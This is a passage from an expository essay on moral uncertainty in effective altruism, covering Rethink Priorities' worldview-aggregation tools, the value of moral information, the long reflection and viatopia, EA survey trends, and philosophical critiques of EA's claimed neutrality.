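The projects' assumed scale can matter just as much. One project, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of threats to humanity to get safety laws passed. By default its scale is over 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project, yet it did poorly in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview. When the researchers multiplied its scale by ten, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining both favoured it, but approval voting still did not. The increase made no difference on a worldview that counts only people alive now, because the extra benefits went to people in the future. With a large enough scale, even a project to support artists came first on almost every worldview.

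Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly because they produced intuitive rankings, so an intuitive result is not independent evidence for a rule. The researchers spent many hours on the scores and found it hard to agree. They also doubt that such scores suit deontologists, who may care more about whether an act is permissible than about how much value it produces. The experiment shows that the rules can give very different results from the same plausible inputs, but it is weak evidence that real donors should fund shrimp welfare.

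### From the simulation to real donations

Rethink Priorities has since adapted the tool to other problems. In one application, delegates again chose shrimp when they had to pick a single type of recipient by ranked-choice voting or the Borda rule. Rethink Priorities called these examples a proof of concept and warned that they relied on contentious assumptions about which animals are sentient and how much welfare they can have.

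In May 2026, Rethink Priorities began to direct real donations with a model built on similar ideas. Its Cross-Cause Fund pools donors' money and divides it among other funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The model gives each worldview a credence and combines these credences with estimates of each fund's cost-effectiveness, allowing for diminishing returns. *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round* describes both the model and the range of funds as works in progress.

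In the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement, one reader worried that the team's backgrounds might bias the result. By the reader's count, half of the researchers had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. The chief executive replied that the reader had misidentified the main contributors, and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He said that every organization in effective altruism, including his own, was biased on the question, and asked critics to challenge particular numbers. The reader answered that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices could be biased without any single number looking wrong. The worry is fair, but donors to this fund can at least change the inputs and see how the shares change, which they can't do with Coefficient Giving's shares.

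## What is it worth to keep moral questions open?

A funder who doesn't know how much a hen matters can divide her money between helping hens and helping people, or spend some of it on trying to find out. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues use a standard method for valuing ordinary forecasts to work out how much she should be willing to pay to find out.

### What a forecast is worth

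Jonny has fifty ice creams and makes $1 on each one he sells. A stall by the beach costs $10 for the day. He will sell all fifty if it is sunny and none if it rains, and he thinks sun and rain are equally likely. Reserving the stall is worth 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × (−$10) = $15 on average, and staying at home is worth nothing, so he should reserve it.

With a perfect forecast, he would reserve the stall only if sun was coming. That is worth 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0 = $20, so he should pay up to $5 for the forecast. The whole $5 comes from rainy days, when the forecast saves him the price of the stall, because on sunny days he would have reserved it anyway.

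Apart from any peace of mind it brings, information is therefore valuable only if it might change what a person does. If Jonny could sell forty ice creams even in the rain, or were too lazy to book a stall whatever the weather, the forecast would be worth nothing to him.

Imperfect information is worth less. If the forecaster is right 90 per cent of the time and Jonny reserves the stall only when she predicts sun, he can expect 0.5 × (0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × (−$10)) = $17.50, so her forecast is worth $2.50. If she is right only 80 per cent of the time, her forecast is worth nothing, because he would do just as well by reserving the stall every day.

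### Paying for moral information

In the book's first moral example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give. The Against Malaria Foundation would provide a year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years. A campaign against cages would spare 380 million hens a year in a cage. She is 99 per cent sure that sparing them has no value, but gives 1 per cent credence to the view that each hen's year outside a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that view is right, the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Its expected value is a hundredth of that, or 38,000 years, so she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

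Suppose she could first learn for certain how much the hens matter. There is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch to the campaign and do an extra 3.7 million years' worth of good. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the price of the nets. If she had to pay for it out of her $10 million budget, she should be willing to spend up to 27 per cent.

Nobody can give someone who is unsure about a moral question certainty, but she could find out what most moral philosophers think. The value of knowing this depends on how often she expects the majority to be right.

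| Reliability of the majority | Her credence that hens matter, if the majority says they do | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 2.3% | nothing |

Her credence rises to only 8.3 per cent in the second row because she started out so doubtful that most verdicts in favour of hens would be mistakes. That is still enough to make the campaign the better choice. If the philosophers were 70 per cent reliable, she would buy the nets whatever they concluded.

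The calculation is sound, but it requires a figure that nobody can measure, and a drop from 90 to 70 per cent makes the philosophers' advice worthless to her. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people look at how often study has changed their views and how much better their decisions became. Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes may reflect overconfidence instead of learning. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people probably overreact to new moral arguments, but add that overconfidence, conformity and self-interest also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

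In the other example, a student from a poor family could work for a charity and save a hundred lives in developing countries, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of twenty-two relatives by 30 per cent each. She has a credence of 0.95 that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 0.05 that they matter equally. If saving a stranger is worth 1 unit on the first view, the law career is worth 0.3 × 22 × 100 = 660. MacAskill and colleagues hold the value of benefits to her family fixed, so the law career is worth 660 on both views, while the charity career is worth 100 on the first and 10,000 on the second. Weighted by her credences, the charity career's average value is 595, which is less than 660, so she should become a lawyer.

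If she learned that the impartial view was true, she would switch and gain 9,340 units. Multiplying that gain by her 0.05 credence in the view gives perfect moral information a value of 467 units, so she should spend up to a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career to get it. A few years of study might teach her nearly as much. She should also spend less time studying if people do most of their good late in their careers, since the time she spends takes years off the end.

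Like Harry's choice of dinner, the result depends on what stays fixed between the two views. Suppose impartiality lowers the value of her family to that of strangers, instead of raising the value of strangers to that of her family. Discovering that impartiality is true would then gain her only 93.4 units, and the information would be worth less than four months of her career. So before she can decide how long to study ethics, she has to decide what stays fixed, which is one of the harder questions in ethics.

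MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that moral information can be very valuable. Even so, foundations rarely pay for research that would provide it. They usually choose a field, such as education, and then look for the best projects within it, though the choice of field often matters more than the choice of project and always involves a moral judgement.

### Keeping options open

If all the stakes in a decision are ten times as large, information about it is worth ten times as much. Moral information should therefore be most valuable for irreversible choices that affect a great many people.

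Suppose that a society could commit permanently to one of two futures. The first is worth 100 on one moral view and nothing on another, the second is worth the reverse, and the two views are equally plausible. Committing now is worth 50 on average. If the society waits until it can tell which view is right with 90 per cent reliability, its choice is worth 90 on average, so it should wait if doing so loses less than 40. Economists call the benefit of delaying a commitment "option value".

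This benefit depends on what people later do with their knowledge. If those in power have only an even chance of following the better argument, and otherwise choose at random, waiting is worth 70 instead of 90. If they would pick the worse future whatever they learned, committing now would be better. The case for leaving decisions to our descendants is therefore weaker the more reason we have to fear that they will choose badly.

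Value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes too entrenched to revise, removes option value altogether because nobody can act on later moral discoveries. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, worries that the first generation able to lock in its values might do so before thinking hard about them, and that those values could be far from the ones it would have reached on reflection. He also thinks the first wave of space settlement could claim nearly all the resources that will ever be within reach, so the rules for dividing them might be hard to change afterwards.

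Researchers disagree about how likely lock-in is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI could preserve an institution's values indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that this argument depends on an institution having unchallenged military and economic power, which no institution has ever had. They think elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are the best protection against such an institution.

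They also doubt that lock-in would matter as much as MacAskill thinks, since markets satisfy people's preferences even when those people are selfish. They acknowledge that this is less reassuring if wellbeing is something other than satisfied preferences. The argument also doesn't cover hens, which can't buy or vote, and whose treatment depends on whether people can still change their values.

### The long reflection

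MacAskill's most ambitious proposal for keeping options open is the long reflection. In the 2018 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he presented it as a goal that people with very different values could share. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then work out what is valuable before settling the stars or building any one kind of civilization. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating this for 10,000 years, which would be 0.001 per cent of humanity's future if humanity lasts a billion years.

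The proposed length of the long reflection varies enormously. In another interview that year MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years, and in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he wrote that many centuries would be worth spending. These figures are best understood as upper limits on the time worth spending, like the student's sixteen years, and the answers might come much sooner. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford was more cautious. In its research agenda, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), it asks whether humanity is likely to be in a situation that calls for such a period at all, and how anyone would bring it about.

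In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity proceed in three phases. It first reaches "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. Before each bold step that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, people would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims, though Ord does not ask for certainty or a halt to all change. He thinks existential security might need only enough binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he is wary of a single world state because it could lock in bad values.

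### Could anyone run it, or end it?

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could begin the long reflection without first making the kind of momentous decision it is supposed to precede. Eliminating existential risk might take a global government or a single dominant power. Keeping the reflection going would then require institutions strong enough to stop people from acting in their own interests. He also doubts that anyone can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and wonders why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would want to stop.

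The economist Robin Hanson develops the objection about control in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), arguing that irreversible change is quite ordinary. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to something people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war. It would also change people's values, because they would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block that consensus, and the reflection might never end.

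Hanson's argument is strong against a plan to stop all irreversible change, but much weaker against a plan to protect later people's ability to choose. Nobody could undo the Industrial Revolution, yet it did not prevent later generations from changing their minds about slavery or votes for women. A law that nobody may ever amend, like the one the US Congress proposed in 1861 to protect slavery, would limit later people's choices. The harder problem is that someone would have to decide which changes limit choice in this way and have the power to stop them.

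Goldstein and Salib present a related dilemma. Free societies grow, and an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 350 times as large in two centuries. If the long reflection had to finish before such a transformation, it would have to block even modest growth, which would be illiberal. But if it just means the arguing and revising that free societies already do, it has been going on for centuries, and it isn't clear what its supporters want to add. One possible addition is safeguards around the few decisions that would end the debate, such as how to allocate space. The long reflection would then be a set of limits on government and business, which is much less ambitious than 10,000 years of philosophy.

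In the effective altruism forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader accepted Hanson's point that an endless reflection would be rather dystopian, but thought extinction, or values that drifted under economic pressure, would be worse. The same reader noted that most human societies changed very little before the Industrial Revolution, so people could probably live with a static one. That makes the reflection easier to sustain, but it also supports Hanson's fear that nobody would end it. Another reader argued that if the decisions that matter come within a century or two, a reflection lasting many centuries will reach its conclusions too late.

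A static society might also be bad at philosophy. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, another forum post, argues that philosophers benefit when other people build things, because engineering raises the status of logical thinking and spreads the skills it needs. Competition between societies also eliminates some bad ideas. A static world, with little war, limits on population and no new settlements, would have less of this competition. But success in competition is a poor test of moral truth, since conquerors have often had terrible values.

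### Why a very good future might still fall short

The long reflection is worthwhile only if getting values right would make a large difference. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that getting them right could matter more than survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, the future will be 10 per cent as good as it could feasibly be. Guaranteeing survival would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent. MacAskill is less sure that anyone knows how to improve the future in this way, so he ranks the two aims as roughly equal priorities.

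The figure of 10 per cent may seem gloomy. In one of the essays, MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and hardly any suffering among animals. They think even this could miss most of what is possible, through a mistake its inhabitants might never notice. Its population could be far too small, if creating more happy people is good. It could mistreat digital minds, or give them full voting rights and let them outvote humans, which would be a grave loss if human values have a special importance. It could pursue pleasure when knowledge and friendship also matter, or pursue all three when only pleasure matters. On many such questions, no answer is acceptable on every plausible view.

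In one model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but a value of only 0.02. If there are five independent factors and every score is equally likely, the expected value is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03.

The model's conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If the value of the future were the average of five factors, a complete failure on one would remove at most a fifth of the possible value. Multiplying makes sense for some pairs, such as the number of people and how well their lives go. It is less clearly right for others, since a happy society with little variety still seems to have most of the value it could have. The model shows how a single error could ruin a future, but it doesn't show that most errors would.

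### Why reflection might not produce agreement

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the hope that people can reach even a narrow target if they aim at it. They conclude that, even in good conditions, most people probably would not come to share the correct moral view and be moved to act on it.

People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support curing malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a poor life. Small moral differences that hardly affect what people support today could therefore lead them to want very different futures.

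Past moral convergence is not much better evidence. Some of it came from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government pushed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other advances happened because mistreated people organized and protested, which chickens and future people can't do.

AI advisers might correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and give each person far more capacity to reflect. But people would still choose which advisers to trust and whether to listen, much as politicians pick advisers who already share their outlook. People may also not act on the views they expect reflection to lead them to. For example, someone who suspects that endless reflection would stop her favouring her partner over a stranger will probably still buy him a birthday present.

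The problem arises whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the true view might seem so alien that people would be unmoved by it or would avoid learning it. If there are none, each person reflects from her own intuitions and by her own standards, so there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same view. Even two convinced utilitarians might never agree on which experiences are best. The argument is stronger if there are no moral facts, because the claim that the true view would seem alien is partly a guess, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think agreement is more likely if there are moral facts.

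In 2018, MacAskill hoped the long reflection would give humanity a shared purpose. If people still disagree at the end of it, they will also need a way to live with the disagreement.

### Trading instead of agreeing

Moral trade, meaning the deals Ord recommended between people with different values, could partly help with this. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Other deals would create things that both sides value. Those who care about bliss and those who care about wisdom could build a society whose members have both. Trade also helps when one side cares much more than the other. A minority concerned about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, as long as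 this was cheap.

Trade needs only some people to reach the right moral view, perhaps as few as one in a million, provided they have something to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this the most likely route to a future with over half of the best feasible value. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments have since led him to raise his estimate to 5 to 10 per cent.

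Deals are hardest to reach between people who want to use every available resource for different purposes. Similar values can make deals even harder. Two groups that each want the universe to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Majorities might also ban what a minority values most, or a few people, none of whom hold the right view, might have all the power.

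MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless people who care about them hand over their resources. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could cancel much of the good that trade achieved, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they have not studied the problem closely, which leaves a large gap in the case for relying on trade.

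MacAskill and Moorhouse use a calculation to argue against gaining as much power as you can, even if you think other people may never come to share your values. Someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by about one part in a million if nobody's values converge. If many people's values would converge, the future is already worth much more, and the same person could probably do more good by slightly improving everyone's chances. They add that there are other objections to seeking power. The figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on a tiny credence, because they consider both possibilities quite likely.

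### A waystation

MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. *Viatopia*, his January 2026 essay for Forethought, defines a viatopia as a society in transition that is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to a teenager who does not know what she wants to do in life but sees that a good education will keep her options open. A viatopia might have very little risk of catastrophe, many possible futures still open, people who are willing and able to examine their values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. This list is provisional, and it does not require a pause of 10,000 years.

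He contrasts this with two other approaches. One is to design a perfect society, but people have repeatedly designed societies that their descendants found appalling. The other is to solve urgent problems one at a time, but this gives no guidance when many large problems arrive together and solving one quickly would close off options elsewhere.

Goldstein and Salib find the goal unclear because MacAskill also requires a viatopia's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. They imagine that a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it is the only option that could reach the threshold.

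MacAskill could answer from *Better Futures*, where he and Moorhouse use the same halfway mark for a "mostly-great" future and say there is "nothing magical" about it. They value a rise from 10 to 20 per cent of the best feasible value as much as a rise from 45 to 55. By that reasoning, he should keep the democracy. But then the threshold doesn't affect the decision, and his advice comes closer to Goldstein and Salib's, which is to choose the institutions with the highest expected value and count their ability to correct moral mistakes as part of that value.

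## Have effective altruists changed their moral views?

Openness to moral arguments is valuable only if people sometimes change their minds because of them. In *Why should effective altruists embrace uncertainty?*, the closing talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, MacAskill (2018) said that effective altruists had already made some very large changes. His most striking individual example was Holden Karnofsky, who he said had "massively changed" his views on the long-term future and the moral status of animals. MacAskill also pointed out that many of the movement's ideas were recent. For example, philosophers hardly discussed population ethics before Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill thought the coming decades might bring ideas that were just as disruptive.

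### Karnofsky's own account

Two years earlier, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had come to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously, to respect the effective altruism community, and to see more promise in projects that give little feedback on whether they are working. He did not report changing his mind about the moral status of animals or the value of future generations. He mentioned farm animals only to say that their welfare was an outstanding cause by Open Philanthropy's criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

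In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his longer write-up for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky explains how he came to worry about AI. In 2007 he met people who feared that a powerful AI system might pursue goals that conflicted with human values. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed to share this fear, so he assumed that the experts had strong objections they had not bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people who worked in AI, and it seemed to him that most of their colleagues were simply uninterested in the question. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was then received much better than Karnofsky had predicted, and he saw no AI researcher use the objection he had thought strongest. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so he had learned very little from the experts' silence.

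All of this concerns facts and how to judge evidence. Karnofsky already shared the community's goal of doing as much good as possible, which was one reason he came to value its members as critics. He also considered whether his new social circle had influenced him, and thought it had played a minor part. He was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had much stronger ties to the community than he did. People are poor judges of why they change their minds, so the effect could have been larger than he thought.

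MacAskill may still have been right that Karnofsky's moral views had changed, but he did not say which arguments had changed them. Karnofsky may, for example, have learned more about what animals feel without changing his mind about how much their suffering counts. MacAskill's other examples were all of changes in factual beliefs. He himself had come to trust published science less after mistakes emerged in health research that effective altruists had relied on. Eric Drexler, who had promoted nanotechnology for decades as a way to end scarcity, had become unsure whether it would do good or harm.

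Some effective altruists have described changes that are plainly moral. One, for example, used to think that enough happiness could outweigh suffering, and now leans towards the view that only suffering matters in itself. A few such accounts can't show how common these changes are.

### Changing causes without changing values

A donor can move her money from malaria to AI safety without changing what she values. Suppose she cares only about people alive now, and $1 million spent on bed nets saves about 310 of them, at $3,200 each. An AI safety grant of the same size would save more lives on average if it cut the risk of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by more than about one in 26 million. If she thinks the grant would cut the risk by one in a billion, she expects it to save 8 lives on average, so she buys nets. If she later revises her estimate to one in a million, she expects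 it to save 8,000, so she switches to AI safety.

Figures on how many people have changed causes are therefore weak evidence about moral views. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42 per cent of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now favoured a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined the movement. Of those who named their old cause, 57 per cent had started with global poverty. When they had to pick one broad area, a little over half of those who had changed chose the long-term future. Few people moved the other way. Of those who picked global poverty, 84 per cent had never changed cause, compared with 45 per cent of those who picked the long-term future.

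Rethink Priorities did not report why people had changed. The answers also depended on people's memories and came only from people still involved in the movement. In another edition of the *EA Survey*, respondents tended to say that the movement's abstract principles had mattered more to them than its specific causes. Fifty-seven per cent thought they would probably have joined even if the community had done little about the causes that interested them most. This is consistent with people changing causes fairly easily while keeping the same principles.

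More recent figures support the same conclusion. *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), which analysed about 1,850 responses, found that AI risks had risen to tie with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause, and that animal welfare was among the leading causes for the first time. But respondents agreed slightly less than in 2022 that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good (the average fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale). Growing concern for future generations is therefore unlikely to explain why AI risks rose in the ratings. Rapid progress in the technology seems a likelier cause.

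One reader of the results similarly said that many people expect dangerous AI within ten years and need not care about distant generations to worry about it. The survey team replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to "longtermist" causes and were also more likely to agree with the statement about the long-term future. So values help to explain who rates AI highly, even if they don't explain why its rating rose. The difference in resource shares is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey's longtermist category included global catastrophic risks, and someone who feared only for people alive today could have chosen it.

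Involvement in the movement was the strongest predictor of a person's priorities. Highly engaged respondents would give 39 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30 per cent to helping people in the near term. For less engaged respondents, the figures were 30 and 46 per cent. People who spend more time in the community may hear better arguments, or they may absorb their friends' views. People who already agree with the movement's leading members may also be more likely to become highly engaged. The surveys cannot separate these explanations because they do not follow the same individuals from year to year.

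### How many are utilitarians?

A few surveys have asked effective altruists which moral theories they accept. Berkey's *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* cites one from 2015 in which 56 per cent called themselves utilitarians. Another 13 per cent accepted some other form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. Virtue ethicists, who put good character at the centre of morality, and deontologists together made up 8 per cent, and 22 per cent had no particular view or didn't know the theories. Dullaghan's *EA Survey 2019 Series* (2019) reported that 80.7 per cent identified with consequentialism, mostly in its utilitarian form, in a survey with 2,513 valid responses.

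We can't tell from the 2015 and 2019 surveys whether effective altruists have moved towards consequentialism or away from it. The consequentialist share of respondents rose from 69 to 81 per cent, but according to Dullaghan, the 2019 question offered a choice of four moral views, without defining them. In 2015, 22 per cent chose no theory. Without them, the consequentialist share that year was about 90 per cent, so it may have fallen by 2019. Neither survey drew a random sample, and the 2019 survey mainly reached people who followed the movement's own media.

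The results suggest that the movement is unusually consequentialist. Berkey compares those from 2015 with a survey of academic philosophers, 26 per cent of whom leaned towards deontology and 18 per cent towards virtue ethics. But it is hard to tell from a label how sure a person is. Someone with a credence of 0.55 in utilitarianism and 0.45 in deontology would probably tick the same box as someone with no doubts about utilitarianism, although the two might act very differently.

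### How much moral disagreement can the movement hold?

Berkey argues that effective altruism can largely welcome people who aren't utilitarians, even if most of its members are. In Berkey's view, a person needs to accept only four claims to belong: that other individuals' needs and interests give her strong reasons to act, that everyone's interests matter equally wherever they live, that evidence should guide her efforts to improve the world, and that well-off people have some duty to help, whether or not they want to.

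Someone who accepts all this may still believe in rights. She could count everyone equally when she decides where to give, yet think it wrong to steal from a rich neighbour in order to give more. She could prefer a world where two people have 20 and 50 units of welfare to one where they have 15 and 56, even though the first world's total is one unit lower. She could also hold a person-affecting view, and so see no special importance in preventing extinction.

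But someone who accepts Berkey's four claims can't consistently give only to compatriots when foreigners would clearly benefit far more. Berkey also thinks that they can count an animal's interests only modestly less than equivalent human interests. Many people who give to malaria charities would reject that limit, unless they think animals such as hens have much weaker interests than humans to begin with.

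The introduction *Effective altruism in depth* includes impartiality among the principles that could change, but on Berkey's account a person who gave up impartiality would no longer be an effective altruist. She would also be missing from the statistics, because Dullaghan left out about 360 people who said they did not broadly subscribe to the movement's basic ideas or could not be described as effective altruists. A survey with that rule will miss most members who revise their deepest principles.

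Berkey wants members to keep working on their remaining moral disagreements. John Rawls thought that citizens of a just liberal society could cooperate without settling their deeper moral differences, but effective altruists are trying to improve the world, so they need to know what counts as an improvement. Berkey recommends that they seek out newcomers who will challenge the views most members hold on questions outside the core.

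### Guide dogs and blindness

Lim argues in *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity* that effective altruists cannot both welcome many moral views and criticize other people's charities as they do. Peter Singer and MacAskill, for example, have both compared the cost of training a guide dog, about $40,000 to $50,000, with the cost of preventing a case of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, which is $20 to $100 in a poor country. For the cost of training one dog, a donor could prevent 400 to 2,500 cases.

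Lim objects that the comparison between the guide dog and trachoma charities assumes they have the same aim. A person might pay for guide dogs because she wants her own society to be fair to disabled people and to include them, and neither value is the same as reducing the total loss of wellbeing. Singer says many such donors follow their heartstrings, but Lim thinks they may instead be acting on a moral view that Singer doesn't share. Effective altruists could still tell the donor that another charity trains equally good dogs for less. They could also say that the trachoma charity does more for wellbeing, but she could agree and keep giving to guide dogs.

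Some effective altruists answer that the idea of effective altruism is neutral, even if particular members are not. Lim replies that Singer and MacAskill made these comparisons in books that introduced the idea to the public. If the idea is neutral, someone could also combine it with egoism, or with a passion for funding rich universities, and call the result effective altruism. To exclude such views, its defenders have to say which moral commitments they rely on.

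Berkey does say so, and his version can answer part of Lim's objection. If everyone's interests matter equally, the donor has to explain why she cares about including blind people in her own country and not in poorer ones, where the same money would probably go further. But effective altruists who give this answer have to defend impartiality openly, as a claim that many thoughtful people reject.

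Moral uncertainty suggests another reply. Someone who finds several moral views plausible can still criticize a donor's view. A donor who cares most about fairness at home should probably have some credence in the view that blindness is equally bad everywhere. If the stakes on the two views are comparable, a difference of 400 to 2,500 cases might outweigh her doubts about that view. But this argument has to start from her own credences, so it doesn't support the charge that she was thoughtless.

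### Consequences by another name?

Stein (2023), in *When We Don't Know What We Owe*, doubts that effective altruism is neutral between moral theories. An effective altruist who says that Carol ought to give to a malaria charity instead of a local library needs some basis for that "ought". If the basis is that the malaria charity will produce more welfare, Stein thinks the claim of neutrality "smells like smuggling", because the effective altruist has assumed utilitarianism without saying so.

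Stein suggests that effective altruists drop the claim that Carol has a duty. They could say that the better results give her a practical reason to choose the malaria charity, much as a better return gives her a reason to choose one investment over another. People with many moral views could accept this, although it would still favour thinking in terms of consequences. But effective altruists would then have no moral grounds for criticising a rich person who gives nothing, which is why Berkey insists on a duty.

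The repair may be unnecessary, because a person can believe that good consequences create a duty to help while accepting that other things create duties too. Many deontologists accept a duty to help others, and Berkey notes that Singer's argument about the drowning child doesn't depend on consequentialism. Stein also describes effective altruists as putting consequences ahead of other moral commitments, but MacAskill's definition of effective altruism rules out means that violate people's rights.

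In another, harder example from Stein, a secular charity can educate a child for $800 a year and a religious charity can do it for $1,000, but the local community prefers the religious schools. If a donor counts every school place as the same kind of benefit, the secular charity is clearly better, because $4,000 pays for five places instead of four. If she counts a place in a school that the community wants as a different kind of benefit, the extra $200 may be worth paying. She has to make this moral judgement before she can measure anything, and a comparison of cost per child would hide it.

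The philosopher Alice Crary makes a more radical criticism in *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021). She objects to the assumption that people think best about morality when they set aside their own feelings and attachments. On some of the views she defends, a person needs trained sensitivities even to notice what matters in a situation. Adding rights or equality to an impartial calculation would not satisfy her, because the calculation would still leave out what only an involved and sensitive person can see.

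Effective altruists can reply that they recommend impartiality for dividing charitable money, not for every part of life, and that people's sensitivities often fail when the victims are far away or belong to another species. Crary could answer that people can learn to notice those victims too. Her view is also hard to fit into the methods of handling moral doubt, which need each theory at least to rank the options. If a person can see what matters only by being involved in a situation, she may be unable to rank the options for a donor in advance. A moral parliament could include delegates for such a view, but without a ranking they might not know how to vote.

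### Openness or drift

When most people change their views in the same direction, they may be responding to a good argument rather than drifting. If there is a good argument for caring about future generations, most people who hear it should become more concerned about them. The change is more likely to reflect openness if people can name the argument that moved them, and if it also persuades people with no friends in the movement. The evidence for openness is stronger still if some members move the other way when the opposing arguments improve, and if a new moral belief sometimes leads members to give up a project they liked.

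If members' moral views had drifted rather than changed in response to arguments, they would grow more alike the longer members stayed, even without new arguments. Few members could state the best case for the view they had left, and people with other views would gradually lose influence or leave. Their departure could move the average opinion in a survey towards utilitarianism even if nobody had changed their mind.

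The evidence on whether effective altruists' moral views have converged is mixed. Respondents in 2024 were sharply divided over whether the long-term future matters most, and average agreement with that idea had barely changed in two years, which suggests little recent convergence on it. Coefficient Giving's main argument for supporting several worldviews has also moved away from utilitarianism and now rests on values that have no common measure. But the gap in views between more and less engaged members is what one would expect if people absorbed the community's views over time, though it has other possible explanations. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people for several years, including those who leave, and ask for their credences and reasons as well as which moral theory they hold.

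## Does moral uncertainty make it impossible to act?

Doing nothing also needs to be justified, even though a person who stays open to every moral argument may wonder whether she is ever entitled to act. If Alice leaves her £20 in the bank, some children sleep without nets, and she has to be able to defend that. An argument that every option is equally hard to justify therefore gives her no reason to prefer inaction. Only one well-known argument, from MacAskill and Mogensen's *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), favours doing as little as possible. The others show either that a particular formula fails or that it is hard to show which option is best.

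### Theories that do not rank the options

Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.99 that she should buy the nets and 0.01 in nihilism, the view that nothing is good, bad, right or wrong. Nihilism causes no problem if it means that every option is worth zero. But a nihilist may deny that options have any value, even zero. To calculate the expected choiceworthiness of buying the nets, Alice would then have to multiply 0.01 by a value that doesn't exist, so the result is undefined. The same is true of every other option, however small her credence in nihilism.

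Jacob Ross argued that a rational person may assume, for practical purposes, that nihilism is false. In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), MacAskill objects that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. He adds that theories on which options are incomparable cause the same problem as nihilism, so the problem is serious for anyone who wants to average over moral theories.

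Ignoring theories that don't rank the two options being compared can lead to circular preferences. For example, one theory might rank A above B, another B above C, and a third C above A, with none of them ranking any other pair. A person who ignores the theories that are silent on each pair will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nihilism alone wouldn't cause this, because she would leave it out of every comparison. The problem comes from theories that rank some pairs but not others, which people are also more likely to believe than nihilism.

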